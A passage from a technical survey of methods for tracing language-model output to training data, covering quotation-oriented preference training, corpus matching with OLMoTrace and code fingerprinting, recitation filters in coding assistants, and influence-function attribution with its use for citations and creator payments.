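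Both use *direct preference optimization*, which trains a model on pairs of texts, one preferred and one rejected. Let *r* be the change in the log probability of a text since this training began. The training minimizes

loss = −ln σ(β(*r*_preferred − *r*_rejected))

where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that scales the difference. At the start, both changes are 0 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. It falls as the preferred text becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The two methods differ in how they choose the pairs.

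| | Quote-Tuning | ParaPO |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the pair | Two of the model's own answers to one question | A memorized passage and another model's paraphrase of it |
| Preferred text | The answer with more wording from Wikipedia | The paraphrase |
| Rejected text | The answer with less | The memorized passage |
| If the historian's sentence were in the collection and memorized | Favors "The Harrow Lane ferry stopped running in 1911, when the second flood took the landing stage." | Favors "A flood in 1911 put an end to the Harrow Lane ferry." |

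**Quote-Tuning** scores each answer by the share of its 25-character strings that also occur in Wikipedia. It pairs answers whose scores differ by more than a set margin and whose lengths are within 10% of each other. Without the length rule, the trained model wrote shorter answers.

Zhang and colleagues used 20,000 questions that people had typed into Google. On new questions of the same kind, the score of Llama 2 7B Chat rose from 34.9% to 54.5%. Picking the highest-scoring of 32 answers from the model without this training gave 50.4% but took much more computation per question. When a base version of the model continued Wikipedia passages, training raised the score from 25.7% to 59.2%.

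Quoting Wikipedia also made answers somewhat more accurate. When asked who had won the most NBA MVP awards, the original model named LeBron James. The trained model correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar and included the phrase "a record six times" from Wikipedia. On a test of common misconceptions, the share of answers both truthful and informative rose from 46.6% to 51.5%. The trained model scored 0.7 to 1.6 points lower than the original on four tests of general ability.

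An answer can get a high score by stringing together stock phrases, since twenty-five characters is only about five words. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't distinguish many short quotations from a few long ones.

**ParaPO.** Chen and colleagues gave a model the first 64 tokens of each of a million web documents and compared the next 32 tokens it generated with the original. They kept the 16,000 passages that the model reproduced most closely and had a larger model paraphrase them. Training on these memorized passages lowered the rate of copying from books from 15.6% to 1.6%, while training on random passages lowered it only to 12.6%.

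In the table below, the web and book columns show the share of prefix prompts for which the model's continuation overlapped the original by more than half. The third column shows the share of 11-word strings in stories, poems and speeches that occur in a large text collection. The last column shows how often the model could supply the opening of a named public-domain book, or a named poem, when asked. Tulu 3 is a chat model built on Llama 3.1.

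| Model | Copied web text | Copied book text | Overlap in creative writing | Requested quotations supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.4% | 15.6% | 17.3% | 26.5% |
| With ParaPO | 21.6% | 1.6% | 12.9% | 1.5% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 19.9% | 1.2% | 8.7% | 28.0% |
| With ParaPO | 15.7% | 0.0% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| With switchable ParaPO, copying off | 7.6% | 0.6% | 6.3% | 10.5% |
| With switchable ParaPO, copying on | 16.1% | 0.4% | 8.6% | 27.5% |

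The basic method left Llama almost unable to quote when asked. A user who asked for the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* would probably have received a paraphrase or something else. Llama's scores also fell by between 2.8 and 4.5 points on tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning.

The switchable version fixes most of this. About half of the pairs carry the instruction "Copying: No" and mark the paraphrase as preferred, while the rest carry "Copying: Yes" and mark the original as preferred. Chen and colleagues also mixed in ordinary preference data to protect the model's other abilities. With copying on, Tulu supplied almost as many requested quotations as before, so the training had suppressed the memorized text without erasing it. With copying off, its score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 32.8 to 23.9. A developer would also have to decide when to turn copying on, since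 a single request can call for both original prose and an exact quotation.

### Marking a quotation for the reader

Neither method teaches a model to mark a quotation. Zhang and colleagues highlight the copied strings with a separate program that checks the answer against an index of Wikipedia, and they leave naming the source to future work. Without that program, readers see more copied text but can't tell that it is copied. Training also slightly discourages quotation marks, because they add strings that don't match the source and so lower the reward.

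ParaPO reduces copying but does not mark any copied passages that remain. Its paraphrases also make an uncredited source harder to trace, because a search for the model's wording would no longer find the historian's page. ParaPO has little effect on shorter matches. In Llama's stories, the share of 11-word strings found in existing text fell from 17.3% to 14.0%, while the share of five-word strings fell from 99.0% to 98.4%. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model learns to change course once it has copied a long run of words.

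Their results suggest that models have some of the information they would need to disclose copying. Training on 16,000 pairs reduced copying from books and web pages that weren't in those pairs. It also lowered the probability the model assigned to other web text, especially the text it had found easiest to predict. Predictable text isn't always memorized, so a model that relied on this signal would also flag some stock phrases. But a developer could pair a memorized passage in quotation marks with the same passage without them, and train the model to prefer the quoted version. Neither Quote-Tuning nor ParaPO uses such pairs.

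## Matching a model's output against its training text

Corpus matching searches the training text for strings from a finished answer, so it requires no change to the model. The best-known tool, OLMoTrace, searches trillions of words in a few seconds. But corpus matching finds only exact wording, and a match doesn't show where the model learned that wording.

### How a suffix array works

Reading the whole training text for every answer would take far too long, so the software builds an index once and searches that. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses a *suffix array*, which lists every position in a text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Suppose the whole training text is the end of the invented ferry sentence, "the second flood took the landing stage". It has seven words, so the array lists seven positions.

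| Text from the starting word to the end | Position of the starting word |
|---|---|
| flood took the landing stage | 3 |
| landing stage | 6 |
| second flood took the landing stage | 2 |
| stage | 7 |
| the landing stage | 5 |
| the second flood took the landing stage | 1 |
| took the landing stage | 4 |

The suffix array is the right-hand column: 3, 6, 2, 7, 5, 1, 4.

If a model writes "the second flood destroyed the ferry", the software finds the longest match starting at the first word by locating where the whole string would go in the sorted list. It belongs between "the landing stage" and "the second flood took the landing stage", since "destroyed" comes before "took". In an alphabetical list, the entry that shares the longest opening with a new string is always one of its two neighbors. The first neighbor shares one word with the model's string and the second shares three, so the longest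 match is "the second flood".

Finding the right place in a list of 4.6 trillion entries takes only a little over 40 comparisons because each one rules out half of the remaining list. OLMoTrace builds on infini-gram, an earlier search engine that stores suffix arrays of this size on fast disks.

### The five steps of OLMoTrace

1. **Find the maximal spans.** The software repeats the lookup from every word of the answer and drops any match that lies inside a longer one. In the toy example, "second flood" and "flood" disappear, which leaves "the second flood" and the later "the". A span can't run past a period or a line break.
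2. **Keep the unusual spans.** The software multiplies together the frequencies of a span's tokens in the training text, and keeps the spans with the lowest results. Suppose "Harrow" is one in 10 million tokens, "Lane" one in 100,000 and "ferry" one in 200,000. "Harrow Lane ferry" then scores 5 × 10⁻¹⁸, while the six common words of "at the end of the day" might score around 5 × 10⁻¹⁴, so the shorter phrase ranks higher. The number of spans kept is 5% of the number of tokens in the answer.
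3. **Retrieve documents.** For each span, the software fetches up to ten training documents that contain it. If there are more than ten, it picks ten at random.
4. **Merge.** Overlapping spans become one highlight in the answer, and snippets from the same document become one entry in the list.
5. **Rank.** A standard search formula called BM25 scores each document by the words it shares with the user's prompt and the model's answer, giving more weight to rare words. The most relevant documents come first, in the strongest color.

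Liu and colleagues first tried keeping the longest spans in the second step, but this led to less relevant documents.

Two of these steps can make it harder to credit a source. Dickens's opening line occurs in more than a thousand training documents, so a user would see ten random ones, and a page that merely quotes the line is as likely to be chosen as an edition of the novel. Merging can also mislead, because no training document contains the whole of a merged highlight. If one did, the first step would have found it as a single span. SimpleTrace, Barmina and colleagues' version, merges spans only if the combined string also occurs in the training text.

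For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, a chat model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), OLMoTrace searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens, covering every stage of the model's training. Liu and colleagues timed the first three steps, which take the most computation, on 98 conversations from Ai2's internal use. The answers averaged 458 tokens, so the tool kept about 23 spans from a typical answer. These steps took 4.46 seconds on average on one server with 64 virtual processors and no graphics chips.

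The documents it finds are only moderately relevant. A human expert rated the top five documents for each conversation from 0 to 3, and the average was 1.90 for the first document and 1.43 for all five. GPT-4o's averages for the same documents were slightly lower, at 1.73 and 1.28. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o's ratings to adjust the settings, which raised its averages to 1.82 and 1.50.

### What a match does and doesn't show

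Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the output or as "supporting evidence or citations" for it. An exact match shows that the string was in the training text, but does not show that the model learned it from the retrieved document.

In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, Simon Willison (2025) recounts asking Olmo 3 for a conference biography of himself. The model wrongly described him as a co-founder of the AI company Cohere and an employee of Anthropic. OLMoTrace found real matches for phrases in the biography, but they were phrases that thousands of people might write. It matched "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in" to a page about someone else, and none of the documents it highlighted had anything to do with Willison.

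Even a document on the right subject can contradict the claim, as the historian's page would if the model got the ferry's closing year wrong. The tool is still useful for checking facts if the reader opens the document. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the user could follow the match to a web page and judge whether to trust the page.

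### Changed words and translations

Exact matching fails gradually as wording changes, because each changed word splits the matching text into shorter pieces that occur in more documents. A thorough paraphrase leaves only stock phrases, so any matches the tool still reports lead to the wrong documents, which is arguably worse than finding nothing.

When a model translates a source, the output no longer shares the source's words. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for explaining models, that verbatim matching suits memorized facts much better than translation, poetry or reasoning. In those cases, it can find strings that occur in the training text, but it doesn't explain how the model combined its sources.

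This limits what researchers can conclude from a lack of matches. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) used the public infini-gram service to trace more than 26,000 English answers by OLMo-2-32B to moral questions. Only about 3.1% of the tokens lay in matching spans, which they take as evidence that the model abstracts from its training text and seldom reproduces it. The figure supports the conclusion that the model seldom reproduces text verbatim, but it would be the same if the model had closely paraphrased an ethics textbook.

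They also traced answers in five other languages and found that most of the matching documents were in the same language as the answer. Among documents with a web address, the share was 89% for Chinese and 85% for Spanish. An exact search could hardly find documents in another language, because an English page would share almost no strings with a Chinese answer, even if the model had learned the answer's argument from that page.

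### Fingerprints for renamed code

Programmers who reuse code often rename its variables, and so do models. Suppose a training file contains this line:

`for trip in trips: total = total + trip.fare`

A model writes the same line with `income` in place of `total`. The exact match splits into two fragments, `for trip in trips:` and `+ trip.fare`, and either could come from many programs.

*Fingerprinting* tolerates such changes because it compares many small pieces of two files and doesn't need one long match. The usual method, Winnowing, comes from software that detects plagiarism in code:

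1. Remove comments, spaces and anything else that doesn't affect what the code does.
2. Cut the rest into overlapping strings of, say, five characters. `trip.fare` gives `trip.`, `rip.f`, `ip.fa`, `p.far` and `.fare`.
3. Convert each string to a number with a *hash function*, which always gives the same number for the same string.
4. Look at four consecutive numbers at a time and keep the smallest. If the five numbers are 71, 18, 64, 90 and 35, both groups of four have 18 as their smallest, so only 18 remains. The numbers kept are the file's fingerprints.
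5. Divide the number of fingerprints that two files share by the number that occur in either.

Four overlapping five-character strings cover eight characters, so any two files that share eight consecutive characters also share at least one fingerprint. Renaming `total` changes only the fingerprints around that word.

Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (May 2026). They cut fragments from code in a public training collection, replaced some of the frequent words with random strings, and searched for the original among 100,000 snippets. The table gives the *mean reciprocal rank*, which is 100% if the right snippet always comes first and 50% if it always comes second.

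| Length of fragment | OLMoTrace | Winnowing | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 26.1% | 20.4% | 10.5% |
| 15 tokens | 31.4% | 46.0% | 35.0% |
| 30 tokens | 39.2% | 68.3% | 68.9% |
| 60 tokens | 44.3% | 84.2% | 89.6% |
| 120 tokens | 53.4% | 91.3% | 95.4% |
| 480 tokens | 67.3% | 97.8% | 99.3% |

Exact-span matching outperformed fingerprinting only on seven-token fragments, which seldom contain a renamed variable. On 60-token fragments, roughly the length of a short function, fingerprinting was about 40 points ahead. Longer fragments contain more renamed variables, which split exact matches into more pieces, but they also provide more evidence for fingerprinting.

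The comparison is slightly uneven. Gurioli and colleagues call their OLMoTrace test preliminary, and they seem to have renamed variables in all the fragments used for it but in only half of those used for the other two columns. But this can't explain most of the gap, because Winnowing's average score fell by only 4.5 points when they raised the chance of replacing each frequent word from 10% to 60%.

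Winnowing is slow on large collections because its search time grows in proportion to the number of files. The hybrid system therefore starts with a small neural network that converts each snippet to a list of numbers, so that similar code gets similar lists. A database quickly finds the 100 nearest snippets, and Winnowing ranks only those.

None of the fragments came from a language model. A model may also add or rewrite statements, but Gurioli and colleagues left out such changes because they would make it unclear which file was the source.

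### Soft search for changed wording

*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) extends suffix arrays to find ordinary prose in which some words have changed. It represents each word as a *vector*, a list of numbers that is similar for words used in similar ways. A search for "olympics gold medalist" also finds "olympic gold medallist", and the program can allow for an added or missing word. Changes to uninformative words such as "the" lower the similarity score less than changes to informative ones.

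The difficulty is the number of possible variants. If each of ten words had ten acceptable substitutes, there would be 10 billion phrases to look up. SoftMatcha 2 builds the phrase one word at a time and, after each word, discards every variant that doesn't occur in the training text. With this and two related shortcuts, each additional word multiplied the number of lookups by 2.3 on average, rather than 5.2 without them. On a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of searches for phrases of up to ten tokens took less than 0.28 seconds.

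To test how much an exact search misses, Yoneda and colleagues searched that collection for questions from seven AI benchmarks. Exact search flagged 338 of 2,564 questions. Soft search flagged 36 more, and the researchers inspected these by hand and found that 29 were real matches. Eighteen had small changes in wording or punctuation, and eleven were the same problem with different numbers. Soft search therefore found about 9% more copied questions, but also raised seven false alarms.

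It would probably also find the historian's sentence after a model had changed 1911 to 1912. But it compares words one at a time, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States", and it would miss a paraphrase with a new sentence structure. Similar wording can also have a different meaning. For example, "olympics silver medalist" scored 85% for similarity to the gold medalist query, which is close enough to suggest copying, but a document about a silver medalist doesn't support a claim about a gold medalist.

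### Code references and output filters

Programming assistants were among the first products to use this kind of matching, because copied code can be subject to license conditions. Before releasing its assistant Copilot widely, GitHub (2021) checked 453,780 Python suggestions from an internal trial against the model's training code. It looked for matches of at least 60 "words", counting brackets and punctuation, or about six lines of typical code.

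The search flagged 473 suggestions, or 0.1%. After removing near-repeats, a GitHub researcher reviewed the remaining 185 by hand and set aside 144, such as lists of prime numbers and standard ways to perform a common task. That left 41 cases of real recitation, about one for every ten weeks that a person used the tool. All 41 occurred in at least ten training files and 35 occurred in more than a hundred, so linking to one matching file could easily credit someone who had also copied the code.

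Copilot now lets users choose whether to block suggestions that match public code or to see them with a reference, which lists the matching files and any license found. According to GitHub's documentation, the software compares a suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in total, with an index of all public repositories on GitHub. It typically finds matches for less than 1% of suggestions. GitHub allows only 10 to 20 milliseconds for the search.

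This index is a substitute for the training text. It leaves out private repositories and code hosted elsewhere, and GitHub updates it only every few months. GitHub also offers the search to other developers through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Microsoft warns that the code index there stops at April 6, 2023. Microsoft also has a similar filter for text other than code, which flags known song lyrics, articles and recipes.

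The documentation for other assistants gives less detail about how matching works. According to Tabnine's *Provenance and Attribution*, Tabnine checks all code from its chat against public code on GitHub and shows the source and license of any match below the answer. Amazon's assistant Kiro can log suggestions that resemble public code, but the feature is off by default, and Kiro's *Code references* gives no minimum length for a match. Google's *How Gemini Code Assist works* says the assistant provides a citation when it "directly quotes at length", but doesn't define the length.

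Google has also used a filter that stops the model in the middle of an answer. Google Cloud's documentation lists "RECITATION" among the reasons a response can end, and describes it as a flag for "unauthorized citations". Such a filter can interrupt legitimate quotation. In *finishReason*, a post on Google's developer forum, the maker of a legal assistant complained that Gemini 3 Flash kept stopping while analyzing contracts and court reports that users had uploaded themselves. Those users already knew where the text came from, so the model didn't need to disclose its source.

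### How near-copies get past a filter

A filter that flags only matches of at least 150 characters will miss a copied 200-character function if one variable name in the middle has been changed. GitHub's researcher acknowledged in 2021 that the tool had difficulty detecting some suggestions with an obvious source. The published match rate of under 1% does not include such copies.

For disclosure, showing matches is better than blocking them. When a filter rejects a suggestion, the assistant may offer another, and a model that has memorized the passage may well repeat it with a different name or an extra comment, which gets it past the filter. The user then gets a near-copy with no reference, whereas a tool that allowed the exact match would have shown its source.

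Copilot checks only inline suggestions that the user accepts unchanged, so a programmer who renames one variable gets no reference.

Fingerprints would catch many of these cases. Cognition's *Code Suggestion Attribution* describes a system for the assistant Codeium that fingerprints code line by line, and argues that exact matching over 150 characters fails as soon as someone adds a comment or renames a variable. Gurioli and colleagues' results support the general argument, but Cognition reports no error rates for its own system. Looser matching also produces more false alarms, and even GitHub's strict search mostly flagged unremarkable code.

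### Who can run the search

Only someone with the training text can check an answer against it. Liu and colleagues note that OLMoTrace would work for any language model whose provider has that text, but most developers don't publish theirs, even when they publish the weights. If outsiders search a copy of the web instead and find no match, they can't tell whether the model wrote something new or the copy lacks the source.

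Ai2 is the clearest example of a developer that lets users match a chat model's answers against its full training data. It offers the OLMoTrace tool in its online Playground, where Willison used it with Olmo 3 in November 2025. He also mentions two other projects with open training data, Stanford's Marin and the Swiss model Apertus, for which outsiders could build an index. Liu and colleagues describe OLMoTrace as fully open-source, but Barmina and colleagues found that Ai2 had released only part of its code, so outsiders would need to do some programming.

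They would also need a lot of storage and processing time. Barmina and colleagues' index of Olmo 3's pretraining text takes up 52 terabytes, and building it took 60,000 to 70,000 processor hours, or about six weeks on a machine with 64 processors. That is a serious expense for a university group but trivial for a company that trains large commercial models.

So cost probably doesn't stop commercial developers from offering tracing. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that tracing can expose copyrighted, personal or toxic material in the training data, which gives a company a reason not to offer it. But a company could offer tracing without publishing its training text, by running the search on its own servers and showing users only the matching words and a link to the original page.

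## Estimating which training documents shaped an output

Researchers use training-data attribution to investigate which documents a model learned from, which corpus matching can't show. They estimate how much less probable an output would be if a document had not been in the training data. These estimates are now almost exact for short training runs on small models, but still poor for pretraining.

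### Leave-one-out influence

Suppose a developer trains one model on everything and another on everything except document *z*. If *p*(*y*) is the first model's probability of an output *y*, and *p*₋*z*(*y*) is the second model's, then the *leave-one-out influence* of *z* on *y* is

ln *p*(*y*) − ln *p*₋*z*(*y*)

Suppose the first model gives the invented ferry sentence a probability of 0.30, and a model trained without the historian's page gives it 0.003. The page's influence is ln(0.30/0.003), or about 4.6. Removing an unrelated page might lower the probability from 0.30 to 0.299, an influence of about 0.003. A negative value means the document made the output less likely.

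Directly measuring each document's effect on an output requires retraining the model once per document, leaving that document out. The result also depends on chance, because two runs on the same data produce different models if the documents come in a different order. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) therefore keeps the order and the starting weights fixed, so that any change in the output must come from the removed data. It estimates how this particular model would have turned out without that data, rather than how a typical model would.

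### The influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought a formula from robust statistics to neural networks. It estimates the effect of removing a document without any retraining:

*I*(*z*, *y*) = ∇*L*(*y*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

- *L* is the *loss*, which is high when the model gives a text a low probability. For the output, *L*(*y*) = −ln *p*(*y*).
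- ∇*L* is the *gradient*, a list with one number per weight. Each number is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases.
- *H* is the *Hessian*, a square table of the curvature of the average training loss. Where the curvature is high, the rest of the training data holds the weights firmly in place, so removing one document moves them less. *H*⁻¹, its inverse, makes this correction.
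- The raised ᵀ means that one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.

Dividing *I* by the number of training documents gives the estimated rise in the output's loss if *z* were missing. Suppose a model has two weights, the output's gradient is (3, 1), the document's gradient is (2, 4), and the curvature is 1 for the first weight and 8 for the second. Then *I* is 3 × 2/1 + 1 × 4/8 = 6.5. With 1,000 training documents, the loss would rise by 0.0065, so the output's probability would fall by about 0.65%.

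The formula assumes that training ended at a minimum where the loss curves upward in every direction. Neural network training usually stops earlier, and the loss can be flat or curve downward in some directions, in which case *H* has no suitable inverse. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that the standard fixes make the formula usable but shift its estimate away from the leave-one-out effect.

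The other obstacle is the size of *H*, which would have 64 billion billion entries for a model with 8 billion weights. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) describes the first use of influence functions on language models with at least 810 million parameters. Its approximation, EK-FAC, handles each layer separately and replaces that layer's part of *H* with a product of much smaller tables. The researchers checked their estimates against a substitute for retraining that takes less computation. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) instead compresses every gradient to a short list of numbers by random projection and averages the results over a handful of trained models, whereas earlier methods of similar accuracy required thousands of models.

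### The linear datamodeling score

The usual test of an influence method compares its predictions with actual retraining:

1. Remove a random part of the training data, often 1%.
2. Retrain the model on the rest and measure how much the loss on the output changes.
3. Predict the same change by adding up the influence scores of the removed documents.
4. Repeat this with many other random removals.
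5. Compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes. This is the *linear datamodeling score*, or LDS. A score of 1 means that the method puts the removals in exactly the right order, and 0 means that it does no better than chance.

Suppose a method gives four documents scores of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Documents removed | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 8 | 7 |
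| First and third | 6 | 2 |
| Second and fourth | 3 | 4 |
| Third and fourth | 1 | 1 |

The method ranks two of the removals in the wrong order, so its LDS is 0.8. The score is based on removing groups of documents, because removing a single document usually has too small an effect to measure.

### Documents that state a fact and documents that influence the answer

Even this test takes too much compute for a large model, because it requires hundreds of training runs. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) instead trained a finished 8-billion-parameter model for one more step on a single passage and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

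Chang and colleagues' method, TrackStar, compresses each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers, corrects for curvature and scales all gradients to the same length. Without the scaling, long and irrelevant passages tend to rank first. They applied it to all 365 million passages the model had trained on, which required an 87-terabyte index, and looked for the sources of 5,415 facts. They compared it with BM25, the word-search formula that OLMoTrace uses to rank documents.

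| Method | Mean reciprocal rank of the first passage that states the fact | Facts with such a passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 68.7% | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| TrackStar | 33.8% | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

Word search was about twice as good as TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages had over twice as much effect on the model. This difference in effect isn't just due to bad search results, because in a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's choices raised the answer's probability by 0.90 points, while sentences labeled as stating the fact raised it by 0.52.

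Many influential passages seem to help the model make a good guess. For example, when asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa. The top passage was a biography of a California professor named Alemayehu Mariam, which may have strengthened the link between the first name and Ethiopia. Other results were noise. For the fact that Cadillac was founded in Detroit, the top passage was an ad for a podcast about comics and 1990s nostalgia.

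An extra training step measures what the model would learn from seeing a passage again, which may differ from what it learned the first time. If the model has already learned from a passage that states the fact, training on it again may change little. The gap in the table could therefore make such passages seem less influential than they were in the original training. The gap also narrowed as models grew and trained for longer.

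Sindlinger and colleagues avoided this problem by retraining. They trained small models with and without the sentences that mention both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. For rarer names, they removed sentences that mention either half. They tested three influence methods on facts that only the model trained on all the sentences had learned. At best, 35% of the ten sentences ranked most influential mentioned both halves in one collection, and 26% in Wikipedia. In Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences from one method, K-FAC, mentioned just one half. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", because scaling gives a name extra weight in a very short text.

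The retraining also showed that some answers depend little on a sentence that states them. Among facts whose two halves appeared together at least ten times, the Wikipedia model got 20.5% right, and the model trained without the supporting sentences still got 17.3% right. There may be no particular document to credit for such an answer.

### Accuracy since 2025

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, works backward through every step of the actual training run and computes exactly how the output would respond to a tiny change in each document's weight in training. It does this without approximating *H*. When they fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on instructions, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance. But analyzing each output takes three to five times as much computation as the training run.

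Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduced this cost by tracing mixtures of outputs together and estimating the individual scores from the results. That saves most of the passes through training but loses a lot of accuracy. Others have tried MAGIC and cheaper methods on pretraining:

| Method | Training it was tested on | LDS |
|---|---|---|
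| MAGIC | Fine-tuning, 92 million parameters | 0.995 |
| SPELL, with 100 passes for 500 outputs | The same | 0.55 |
| SPELL, with 50 passes for 500 outputs | The same | 0.39 |
| MAGIC | 100-step stretches of pretraining, 152 million parameters | 0.86–0.99 |
| MAGIC | A whole pretraining run, 86 million parameters | 0.17–0.22 |
| STRIDE | Pretraining, 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters | 0.16–0.18 |
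| LoGRA | The same | 0.11–0.13 |
| Text similarity (GTE) | The same | 0.10–0.13 |

The MAGIC results for pretraining come from *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026), a study of models trained on web text and arithmetic. In the full run, the derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% at each step. Even 0.4% growth compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵² over 30,518 steps, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Capping the derivative made every score finite but left them nearly useless.

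*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) trains small adjustments to a model's internal activations, each of which imitates the effect of training on one random subset of the data. To score documents, it measures how each adjustment changes the output and looks for a small set of documents that would explain all the changes, much as ContextCite does for sentences in the input. STRIDE has the best pretraining scores in the paper's comparison, but its score of 0.17 is a weak correlation. At the largest size, a text-similarity program that doesn't use the language model scored 0.13, higher than the gradient-based LoGRA at 0.11.

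Text similarity can also seem better at identifying influential documents than it is. Dagli and colleagues planted test problems in a model's training data and searched for the planted copies. AirRep, a similarity-based method, found 89.8% of the copies of problems the model had memorized and 94.2% of the copies of problems it hadn't, so it was evidently finding matching text whether or not that text had affected the model. LoGRA found 62.1% of the copies, and LoGRA and STRIDE together found 74.2%.

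### Why confident copying can score low

Verbatim reproduction is a difficult case for gradient methods, because the gradient shrinks as the model becomes surer of the text. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, express this by comparing the usual loss for a token, −ln *p*, with the *negative log-odds*, −ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)):

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − *p*) × gradient of the negative log-odds

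The factor is 0.5 for a token to which the model gives a probability of 0.5, but only 0.01 for a token to which it gives 0.99. A memorized passage consists mostly of tokens the model predicts with near certainty, so the document it came from can have a tiny gradient and rank below documents that merely resemble the output.

Yu and colleagues taught a 4-billion-parameter model invented facts, so that only the documents they supplied could be the source. They used the log-odds gradient and scored each document by its highest-scoring tokens instead of all of them. With these changes, several methods found 35 to 72 percentage points more of the true sources. They tested only fine-tuned models, but the changes take little compute and should help most with copied text.

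Sources also became harder to find as more documents taught the same fact in different words. When Yu and colleagues increased the number of documents per fact from one to 50, the share of true sources that TRAK found fell from about 90% to below 10%, and the share that EK-FAC found fell from 70% to 45%.

### Two identical documents

Suppose a news site reposts the historian's page, and both copies end up in the training data. One copy is enough for the model to learn the ferry sentence.

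| Copies in the training data | Probability of the sentence |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.32 |
| Only the historian's page | 0.30 |
| Only the news site's copy | 0.30 |
| Neither | 0.003 |

Removing either copy lowers the probability from 0.32 to 0.30, so each has a leave-one-out influence of ln(0.32/0.30), or 0.06. Removing both lowers it to 0.003, which gives a joint influence of ln(0.32/0.003), or 4.7. Before the repost, the historian's page had an influence of 4.6. Someone else's copying has therefore removed almost all of the historian's credit, though the model still outputs the historian's sentence word for word.

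As with Dickens's opening line, better estimates would not fix this. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves that, in an idealized model where one example of a kind is enough, every example with a duplicate gets a leave-one-out value of exactly zero. If the model instead needs both copies to learn the sentence, removing either one can have a large effect, and each then gets nearly full credit.

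The linear datamodeling score would barely reflect this problem. If each test removes a random 1% of the data, only about one test in 10,000 removes both copies, so a method could score close to 1 while giving neither page any credit.

The *Shapley value*, from game theory, divides the credit better. It averages a document's added effect over every order in which the documents could join the training data. Whichever copy of the ferry page comes first adds 4.6 and the second adds 0.06, so each copy gets the average, 2.3. With *m* copies, each gets about 1/*m* of the credit, so a page that prints Dickens's opening line would get about a thousandth.

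Exact Shapley values require far too many training runs, although *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) approximates them by adding up each document's contribution at every step of a single run. A reader would also find equal division unfair. The historian and the reposting site each get half the credit, and if nine more sites repost the page, the historian's share drops to one-eleventh. Identical texts have identical gradients, so TrackStar can't tell the original from a copy either. A developer could use corpus matching to group the copies, estimate the influence of the whole group, and credit the page that has the earliest date.

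### Influence scores as citations

Influence scores have an advantage over every other kind of citation a model could give for what it learned in training because they estimate what caused the output. They could in principle identify a document whose idea the model has completely reworded, which a search for matching strings would miss. They can also help developers understand why a model made a mistake.

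But a reader who follows a citation wants to check a claim, and a biography of someone with the same first name doesn't help. BM25 would serve that reader better and use a tiny fraction of the compute. A hybrid could use word search to find documents that state the claim and influence scores to choose among them, but the influence scores would add little at an LDS of 0.17.

The rankings are also unstable. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of 512 tokens in training runs that differed in random seed, batch size or optimizer. The rank correlation between runs was never above 0.09, although the rankings predicted the effects of retraining well within each run. A developer who retrained a model on the same data could end up with a very different list of citations. Ilyas and Engstrom would reasonably reply that the list should describe the model that wrote the answer, but the change would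 still be hard to explain to an author who had dropped off the list.

### Influence scores as a basis for payment

*Training Data Attribution (TDA)* (2025) argues for paying creators a small amount whenever their work influences an output, much as Spotify pays musicians. AI companies would then not have to negotiate a price before anyone knows what the work is worth. *Computational Copyright* (2023) proposes such royalties for AI music, arguing that they would include creators, whereas blocking measures exclude them. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) proposes dividing the money by Shapley value among copyright owners rather than individual works. This reduces the number of participants, but even with ten owners there are 1,024 possible combinations of data to evaluate.

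Authors could be paid for influential documents even if those documents don't state what the model said. The professor's biography is useless as a citation, but if it helped the model answer, its author has some claim to a share. Errors in payments could also average out over millions of outputs, unlike errors in citations.

Averaging would not remove systematic errors, however. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistaken influence scores could lead to unfair compensation, and their results suggest that people who publish very short texts full of names would gain. Chang and colleagues found that passages that repeat the answer many times can also rank too high. Once money depended on the scores, people would write pages to exploit both flaws, and they would also earn money by reposting other people's work.

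Anyone paying for text according to these scores would also have to decide how to treat negative ones. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, worked arithmetic examples and simple facts were two to three times as common as expected among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. Paying for positive scores and ignoring negative ones would therefore partly reward text for having unpredictable effects.

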